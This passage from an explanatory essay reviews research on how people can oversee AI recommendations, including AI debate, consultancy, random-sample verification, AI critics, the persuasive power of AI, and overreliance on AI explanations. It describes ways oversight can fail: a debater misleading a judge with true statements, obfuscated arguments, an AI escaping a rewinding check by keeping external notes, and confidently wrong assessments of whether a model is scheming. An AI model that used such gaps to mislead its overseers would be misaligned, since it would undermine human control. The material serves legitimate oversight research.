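| Of 200 similar projects, 20 could not build their second stage | Yes, against the projects' records |
| There is a 10% chance that something will block this town's second stage | No, because nothing she could observe today would refute it |
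| Costs that fall on later taxpayers should count for less | No, because it is a value judgement |

The third statement gives her a partial way around the difficulty with the fourth. She can't check the 10%, but if the AI bases it on past projects, she can check whether it described them correctly. She doesn't have to catch every mistake, since 21 failures out of 200 would lead to almost the same estimate as 20. If the AI had misreported at least 20 of the 200 projects, checking 29 at random would give her a more than 95% chance of finding at least one of them. She would still have to judge whether the past projects resemble her own.

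*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to check long computations without trusting the AI that performed them. The paper calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on change. If the result of a robust computation is wrong, many of those answers must be wrong, so a small random sample will probably include one. In a test on computations that relied on up to 67 million answers, an automatic checker typically looked at about 76. The checker also returned the AI to an earlier point in the conversation before asking each new question, so that the AI couldn't adjust its answer to fit the others. Returning the AI to an earlier point works only if it can't keep notes outside the conversation.

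A single wrong assumption can often change which wall is better. A small random sample of the premises would probably miss it, so the official should first check the premises that could change the choice.

The protocol also needs a complete list of requirements before the questioning begins. She can write one for a claim about 20 plots, but nobody can write one for the claim that the town will be able to raise its wall in 25 years.

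### Giving each judge one step

A plan with hundreds of premises is too much for one careful reader to check, so several people could each check a part. In an experiment by Ought (2020), William Saunders and four colleagues tested an extreme version called factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then argued for it with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. One judge might estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while another assessed a single subclaim from its quotations. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low,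 the main claim failed.

Without the arguments, the judges could only guess, and were right about 20 of 51 claims. With the arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. However, the researchers had already seen the results when they picked the best-performing rules for combining the judges' estimates. Under another reasonable set of rules, 40% of the accepted claims were false. People who looked at the same step often disagreed widely, and on average leaned towards believing it.

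The mistakes are more useful to the official than the scores. The researchers examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected his excitement to the politics.

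The same gap could easily appear in the case for the staged wall. "The land is empty" and "the town can afford the work" seem to support "the town will be able to raise the wall". Someone who sees only those three statements may not notice that the first is about today and the last is about 25 years from now.

### Asking another AI for criticism

The second expert in Ought's experiment probably noticed some of the gaps but couldn't point them out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no sentence in a review states what an argument has left out. Ought suggested letting critics use their own words.

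A language model can write such criticism. According to Zhang and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. If a second AI writes "This plan fails if anyone builds on the strip", the official only has to decide whether the problem is real, not think of it herself. She can start by checking the land register. Zhang and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people are better at evaluating arguments put to them than at scrutinising their own.

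A critic can be wrong too. If developers reward it for finding faults, it may produce 30 objections to a good plan, and the official will have to work through them all. She might ask for the three objections most likely to change the choice of wall, each with a record she can look up. A critic from a different developer seems better, since a copy of the planning AI may overlook the same things.

The planning AI should also have a chance to reply, which makes the exchange a debate between the two AIs. The planner might point out that the town already has a legal right to buy the strip, and the critic might answer that this right expires in ten years.

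### Setting two AIs against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Debate can save the judge a lot of work because the opponent chooses what to check. Finding the one plot with a house on it took 59 random checks, but an opponent who knows where the house is can name the plot, and the official needs to check only that one.

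The same thing can happen when the disagreement is deeper in the argument. Suppose one AI says that staging is cheaper on average. Its opponent accepts the building costs and the interest rate but disputes the 10% chance of blocking. The first AI defends the figure by saying the owner has no plans for the land, and the opponent gives the number of a planning application the owner filed last month. The official can look up that application without assessing anything the two AIs agree on. Guan and colleagues explain that, in an idealised mathematical version of debate, a judge with very little computing power can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone.

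Guan and colleagues object that debate assumes one of the two AIs is truthful, although people most need to supervise AIs when they don't know whether they can trust any of them. Even if one AI is truthful, a dishonest opponent can build an argument so complicated that the truthful one struggles to find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Debate also won't bring up facts that neither AI knows, such as the limestone if neither has read the geological survey.

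A debate between two options can also hide what they have in common. The AIs defending the staged wall and the high wall both argue for a wall, so neither has a reason to suggest moving the lowest streets inland. The official could have a third AI argue for that option, or ask both debaters to list the assumptions their plans share.

### What judges learned from debates

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They usually assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy resembles the official's usual situation, since she has one AI with one recommendation.

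In experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and by Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Many of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. But in debates, making the AIs more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

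The hidden text seems to have mattered a great deal. When Kenton and colleagues ran debates without hidden text in 2024, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered the questions on their own. The official's position is closer to that of the judges who couldn't see the text, because the AI has processed thousands of documents she will never read. She may therefore benefit from debate, provided she can check the quotations.

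Two more recent experiments measured people's accuracy before and after they read the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

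| Subject | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific and technological developments | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but consultancy didn't. A single adviser could even talk people out of a correct view. When the consultant in the COVID-19 experiment disagreed with people who held mainstream beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

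In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They knew more about the subjects than the judges did, but had no text that the judges couldn't see. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which helps explain the low accuracy at the start. Even after the debate, judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it. With about 100 people in each group, the final gap could easily be due to chance, so the improvement within the debate group is the stronger evidence.

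Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time may also make consultancy look worse than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recommends comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would choose. If the AI chose correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be right equally often, and debate would have to do better than that. But an official who always agrees with the AI has no protection when it is wrong, and she gets only one decision about a sea wall.

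Several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked after reading the debate. The official could ask a few colleagues to read the debate separately and vote, though people who read the same arguments may all make the same mistake.

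Judges' confidence was more informative than Kahneman and Klein's warning about it suggests. After a debate, 75% of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61% of all judges. However, only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident.

Having a weaker AI judge the debate would save the official's time, but it doesn't work reliably. In the same research, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

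All these experiments used questions with known answers, so they can't show how often debate leads people to the better forty-year strategy. Debate may be most useful to the official as a way to discover premises. The AI that defends the high wall has a strong reason to mention the strip of land, and she benefits from hearing about it even if she chooses the staged wall.

### Can true statements mislead her?

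Two debaters can stick to the truth and still leave the official with a false impression. "Nobody has built on the strip in 80 years" and "Developers have built on both neighbouring strips since 2020" could both be true, but the official would expect the land to stay empty after hearing the first and expect houses after hearing the second. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can keep a good chance of winning while using its arguments to tell the judge something unrelated to the question.

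An opponent has a reason to correct a misleading impression about the strip by supplying the other fact, because that fact helps its case, but it has no such reason when the impression is about something else. Both AIs might describe the town council as slow and indecisive, one to argue for building everything now and the other for starting small. The official might then choose the right wall but come away with an unfair opinion of the council, which could influence her next decision.

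Holland and colleagues suggest that the cross-examiner look for small biases that persist over many rounds, but their mathematical guarantee covers only the kind of bias in their model. The official can also decide what she wants to know before either AI describes it. If she asks how many strips like this one existed along the coast 25 years ago and how many now have buildings on them, both AIs have to answer the same question, and she can check their figures. This makes it harder for them to choose only favorable facts, though they may still argue about what counts as a similar strip.

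### What if the AI argues better than any person?

When the official checks premises by talking with an AI, the AI may persuade them, and AI is now very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again.

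The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI systems raised it by about 13. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

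The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, not whether their views became more or less accurate. Learning several relevant facts should sometimes change a person's mind. But the official can't check 294 words of claims as fast as the AI can write them, and if she accepts the staged wall because the case for it sounds overwhelming, she has accepted those claims without checking them.

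Both sides in a debate are equally skilled, so their persuasiveness may largely cancel out. In support of this, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AIs made judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates. However, debate depends on the truth being easier to defend. If a false premise makes a simpler story, two equally skilled debaters could still lead the official to the wrong answer.

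Limiting the length of replies would also give the official more time to check them. Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters only 100 words per turn, mainly to keep people's attention. But a word limit would not make the AI harmless, because an AI limited to about 50 words was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

Zhang and colleagues' protocol offers better protection where it applies, because the official accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, and a persuasive argument can't change which houses are in the land register. But she still has to judge how likely it is that something blocks the wall in 25 years. She could write down her own estimate before she reads the AI's case, as Carro and colleagues' judges did with their answers. If she starts at 30% and finishes at 10%, she can ask which facts changed her mind and whether she has checked them.

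## Do people judge better when they are shown the reasoning?

If the official writes down her own estimate before she reads the AI's case, she can see that the case changed her mind, but not whether it improved her estimate. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers by comparing people who see an AI's reasons with people who don't. In these experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

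### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people hired online to each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims' writers had based them on Wikipedia and tried to make them as misleading as possible. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

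One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs that a search program had found on Wikipedia. A third saw short explanations in which ChatGPT judged each claim true or false and gave its reasons. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
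| The claim and ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| The claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Across all the claims, ChatGPT's explanations were as useful as the paragraphs, and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

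We can also use the table to estimate how reliable an AI has to be before its explanation is more useful than the source material. Compared with the paragraphs, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. The gains and losses balance if ChatGPT is right in 19 cases out of 27, or about 70% of the time. This figure is rough because each group had only 16 people and readers of a different AI's explanations might behave differently. But an official with a forty-year plan can't find out whether her AI is right about such plans more than 70% of the time.

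This experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably get more of the claims right. But its remaining mistakes could be just as convincing, or more convincing if its training rewarded people's approval, as Wen and colleagues' experiments showed.

A larger experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), tested whether a person and an AI together can do better than either alone. In the earlier studies the paper reviews, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI alone would have been more accurate than people with its help. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

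A person has little to add when the AI is so much better, so the researchers chose three tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. In two of them, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Each group had about 100 people. Some groups saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the most influential words in the reviews, and for the logic questions it was a short argument by a human expert.

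On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

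With the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. They could learn this because the program told them after every review whether they had been right, which is feedback an official doesn't get on a forty-year plan.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Si and colleagues found something similar when they showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. These people relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than those who had only read the paragraphs.

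Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them judge better. On the beer reviews, one group saw highlighted passages chosen by a human expert, and the AI added the opposing case when it was unsure. In that group, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw no explanation, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

None of these tasks is much like judging a strategy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* left out ambiguous reviews because accuracy has no meaning without a clear right answer. The choice between the two sea walls has no clear right answer either, so the same rule would exclude it.

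### Explanations that people can check

Many experiments on explanations have given disappointing results. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation, even one that describes how the AI reasoned, is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

Suppose the AI says that the owner of the strip of land behind the sea wall has no plans to build. If it gave the official the address of the public register of planning applications, she could catch a mistake in a few minutes. Three paragraphs about the local property market might describe the AI's reasoning perfectly and still give her nothing to check.

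Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation is given. If they are right, disclosing premises should improve the official's judgement mainly through the premises she can check. Learning which ones she can't check may also help her, but the experiments above did not measure that.

Checking an AI's reasoning takes effort, and people often don't do it even when they can. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* analyzed a sample of participants' accounts of how they had used the AI. Only 17 people, or 5%, said they had used the explanations to check its reasoning, while 9% said they had used them to get through the text faster. On the logic questions, only 2% said they had checked. Verifying an argument about a logic puzzle takes much of the work of solving the puzzle.

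An AI could reduce that effort by placing the evidence beside each claim. Si and colleagues tried this with a fifth group, which saw ChatGPT's explanation, the ten paragraphs, and citations linking the two. This reduced people's reliance on wrong explanations, but the group was no more accurate than people who saw the paragraphs alone. Easy access to the evidence doesn't guarantee better judgement, especially when the evidence is hard to interpret. People who read only the paragraphs were right just 54% of the time on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong.

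Another remedy is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and in one version people give their own answer before they see the AI's. According to Zhang and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did.

A screen's layout may have a milder effect of the same kind. For the logic questions, the researchers put everything from the AI in a separate panel on the right, to discourage people from following it blindly. More people solved these questions first and used the AI to check their answers, whereas with the reviews they more often started from the AI's answer. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. But a town could easily put the costs, the tide records and a blank space for the official's own choice on page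 1, and the AI's recommendation on page 5.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues had people deliberate with a language model about graduate admissions. Zhang and colleagues report that in this exploratory study, deliberation led people to rely on the AI more appropriately and make better decisions. Admissions are closer to strategy than beer reviews are, because two tutors may disagree on how much a brilliant research project makes up for poor grades, and nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Whether decisions are "better" therefore depends on the standard the researchers choose, which might be the verdict of an admissions committee with its own habits and mistakes.

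### Reviewing an AI's decisions one at a time

The US Army developed the After-Action Review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. A leader takes the group through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to improve. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted it for people who have to decide when to trust an AI.

One test used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two AI players buy troops each round and try to destroy each other's bases. The game ends with a winner, but a player can make a poor purchase and still win, so the result doesn't show whether any one decision was good. People also saw an explanation of the AI's choices, which included the purchases it had considered, the replies it expected from its opponent, the situations it predicted, and its estimate of how good each situation was.

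In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues had 11 students go through these steps every few rounds:

1. Say what should happen in the next three rounds.
2. Watch them, then describe what happened.
3. Say why it happened, read the AI's explanation, and say why the AI acted as it did.
4. Say what the AI should do differently, and whether you would let it make such decisions for you.

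Many students said the steps kept their thinking organised. But several also confidently described the AI's long-term plan, although the AI looked only two rounds ahead and the explanation contained no such plan. An official reading a tidy document about a sea wall could make the same mistake, and believe the AI had considered conditions in 2050 when it had only extended this year's figures. One student complained that nothing showed where the AI's numbers came from, which a statement of sources would do.

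This study had no comparison group, so it could not show that the steps improved anyone's judgement. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared people who used the steps with people who didn't. All 65 participants had experience of strategy games, but none had taken a class in AI. Both groups watched the same game, saw the same explanations and looked for problems in the AI's reasoning at two points. The 33 people who used the steps also had to say why the AI had acted as it did and what they would change. They could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

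The researchers knew of ten faults in the explanations. All were based on mistakes the AI made naturally, though the researchers had exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. In one, the AI estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine and 0.1% if it bought two.

| Average per person | With the review steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
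| Share of the ten known faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

Since both groups saw the same explanations, the difference must come from how people used them. A larger share of the review group's reports were also correct, so the group was not just guessing more often. This may be the section's most useful result for someone designing a disclosure, because it suggests that a list of premises could achieve little by itself but considerably more with a few questions the reader has to answer about each premise.

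The review group still missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though its only task was to find them. The experiment also can't show whether the extra questions, the labels or the rule about finishing each row made the difference. The faults broke the rules of the game or contradicted other predictions, so a careful reader could recognise them without knowing whether the AI's overall strategy was wise. A similar fault in a sea-wall plan would be a budget that lists the low wall at £40 million on one page and £60 million on another.

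The official could use the steps herself by first writing down which wall she expects the AI to recommend and why. She would then read its recommendation, explain in her own words how it follows from the premises, and say which premise she would change. If she can't explain how it follows, she has found a gap in the argument.

### Experts judging open-ended research

Research, like strategy, has no answer key for which idea to pursue or when to abandon one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had experts grade two research projects carried out by AI agents, systems that can run experiments, search the web and write up results by themselves.

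Kirgis and colleagues started with two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, and computing power for experiments. One or more of the people who wrote the original paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

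On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas seemed reasonable to the graders. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and never started over, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Much of the graders' criticism was about the reasoning. One agent was supposed to design a method for detecting when a model's data have changed. It tried six measures, found that none helped, and concluded that no such measure could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Readers can see that six failures don't prove impossibility even if they don't know whether a working method exists.

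Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. The agents reported their negative findings and dropped more marketable claims that the evidence didn't support. The papers were therefore fairly honest accounts of poor research, and expert readers could tell that the research was poor. This is encouraging for disclosure, but few officials will have spent months studying the same question as their AI, as these experts had.

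The accounts were also hard to read, even after the researchers asked the agents to make them more accessible. David Africa, who graded the other paper, found it so dense and full of qualifications that it often obscured what the agent had done. When critics pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats. An important caveat can be hard to notice among so many, just as an important premise can be in a list of 300.

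The critics in this case were other AI systems, which reviewed drafts throughout the project. They raised many of the points the graders later considered most damaging, such as hand-picked examples, but included them in a long list of minor complaints. The agents then gave the serious and minor complaints similar weight. No draft passed the agents' own review, but both final papers were bad, so we can't tell from this whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

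### How to score judgement without an answer key

None of these experiments asked people to choose a strategy whose results are decades away. Researchers running such an experiment would first have to decide how to score the choices without knowing the correct answers, and three methods are available.

The simplest measure is agreement among experts. The NeurIPS conference measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers.

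Agreement of 75% may sound high, but committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure of agreement is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the committees it is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33. If experts on sea walls agree no more than that, an official's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence about her judgement.

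Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose ten officials are evenly split between the two walls. They all read the same persuasive page from the AI, and nine then choose the staged wall. They may have learned something true and important from the page, or it may have misled them. Researchers could learn more by giving some officials the underlying facts without the AI's argument and checking whether they make the same choice.

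The second substitute is to plant errors and count how many people find them. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) proposes judging an explanation or review method by whether it helps people notice a deliberate change to an AI. To test this, Dodge made altered versions of a game-playing AI and asked people to rank them.

For the sea wall, researchers could write two versions of the AI's plan, one of which falsely states that the town owns the strip of land. Some officials would see only the recommendation and a summary, while others would also see the premises and the land register. The results might look like this:

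| What officials saw | Objected to the plan with the false premise | Objected to the accurate plan |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and summary | 30% | 10% |
| Premises and land register as well | 60% | 40% |

Seeing the premises made officials more suspicious but no better at telling the flawed plan from the accurate one. They caught the planted error twice as often, a rise of 30 points, but their objections to the accurate plan also rose by 30 points. Any test with planted errors therefore needs accurate plans for comparison.

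Such tests cover only errors that the researchers already know about, so they can't cover wrong estimates of what will happen in 25 years. The researchers may also fail to credit a reader who finds a real fault that they missed. Khanna and colleagues counted only their ten known faults, so some of the 82% of the review group's reports that matched none of them may still have been correct. And people who know that their job is to find faults probably search harder than an official who has several other documents to read.

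Expert verdicts, the third substitute, can cover the quality of a whole plan, including options that it left out, but they also reflect the experts' own preferences. The graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have marked down a different approach. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. They published the reviews and invite other experts to judge the work.

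Hiding the papers' origin would remove one source of bias but could add others. Anonymous conference reviewers often know less about the question and have only a few hours. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that passed, which would make the AI's work look better than it is, just as showing the official only the highest-rated of 100 water plans would.

An expert's verdict is even less informative for a forty-year strategy. The NeurIPS paper could compare the agents' conclusions with the results of its own experiments, but no expert on coastal planning has seen this town's next 40 years. Such an expert can say with some authority whether the plan considers the right options and whether its conclusions follow, but can only offer another forecast of whether the town will be able to raise its wall.

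Researchers can also score how a person relies on an AI. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether relying on it was sensible given what the person knew. Only the second can be scored when the outcome is decades away. By that standard, an official who accepts the claim about the land without opening the register has relied on the AI badly, even if the land is empty. If she checks the register and asks a planning lawyer about the owner's rights before accepting the claim, she has relied on it well, even if a new law blocks the wall in 2045. Researchers could record which premises each official checked and what she did when a check failed. But an official can check ten facts carefully and still misjudge the chance that the town will need a higher wall.

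## What can evaluators do when the reasoning is beyond them?

An AI could truthfully disclose every premise of a plan and still leave the official unable to judge it. The reasons might be of a kind she has never encountered, or each might be familiar but together they might be too numerous and interdependent for anyone to combine correctly.

### A move that looked like a mistake

The best-known example of unfamiliar reasoning is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The program played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals considered such a move bad play and had an estimated chance of about one in ten thousand of choosing it. Many players thought somebody had put the stone in the wrong place. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology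 and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

Seeing the program's data would probably not have helped the players much. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes a commentator who examined that data after the match and found that AlphaGo was set to play a different move and switched only after Lee's 36th. The data could show which continuations the program had compared and how it rated them, but not a principle that a player would recognise. Andrulis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that making this move predictable through explanation would be far harder than anything attempted with existing methods.

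Experts were also right about some of AlphaGo's odd moves. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recounts that in the fourth game, the program failed to recognise the importance of Lee's 78th move. Experts judged its next few moves to be poor, and it lost. They had thought AlphaGo was playing badly in both games, and learned from the results that they were wrong about one and right about the other. An official with a baffling forty-year plan has no result she can use to determine whether the plan is good or bad.

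Players did learn from AlphaGo. Professionals were trying early fifth-line moves within months, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research from 2023 showing that human play had improved. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures how strongly the fate of each part of the board depended on the others. This interdependence peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory, but it had been rising since about 2008, so AlphaGo can't explain all of the change. Human players still made more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulated, while a group of competing programs seemed to keep their error rates low. People seem to have taken up more complicated positions without matching the programs' skill at playing them. They could also test a new idea over thousands of games, which a town building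 a single sea wall can't do.

### Teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can also look for unfamiliar ideas inside a program and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, without human games to imitate.

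They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that they could compare with the program's internal state. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. Let z⁺ₜ be its internal state at step t of the continuation it prefers, and z⁻ₜ the state at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The concept had to be at least as strong throughout the preferred plan as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, it had to be no stronger throughout the preferred plan than in the worse one.

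Many of the concepts found this way were familiar or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it played better in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because patterns from human games could express them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

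Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part in the human experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or described them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
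|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. The pawn's new position exposed Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better game. The plan depended on the pawn's new position, without which White would be lost. The grandmaster saw the pawn's importance only after reading the continuation, and then called the idea "clever".

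The study had only four players and no comparison group, so Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the lesson may have partly taught the players to expect strange moves in general. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they were more used to other strategies. An official might likewise understand an unusual plan but not dare to choose it.

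An AI could also teach the official by example, by showing her 20 coastal towns and the wall it would choose for each. But agreeing with AlphaZero is a sign of progress only because AlphaZero is so good at winning. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test for usefulness in chess than in science or medicine. If nobody knows whether the AI chooses walls well, its examples could teach the official its mistakes as effectively as its good choices.

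### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

The second difficulty, too many interdependent premises, is central to Bowkis and colleagues' argument about AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe. People, and later the agents themselves, combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps assess its successor.

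Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be confidently wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the research. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the dangerous model. That judgement is hard to supervise, and a mistake may go unnoticed until after the model is in use.

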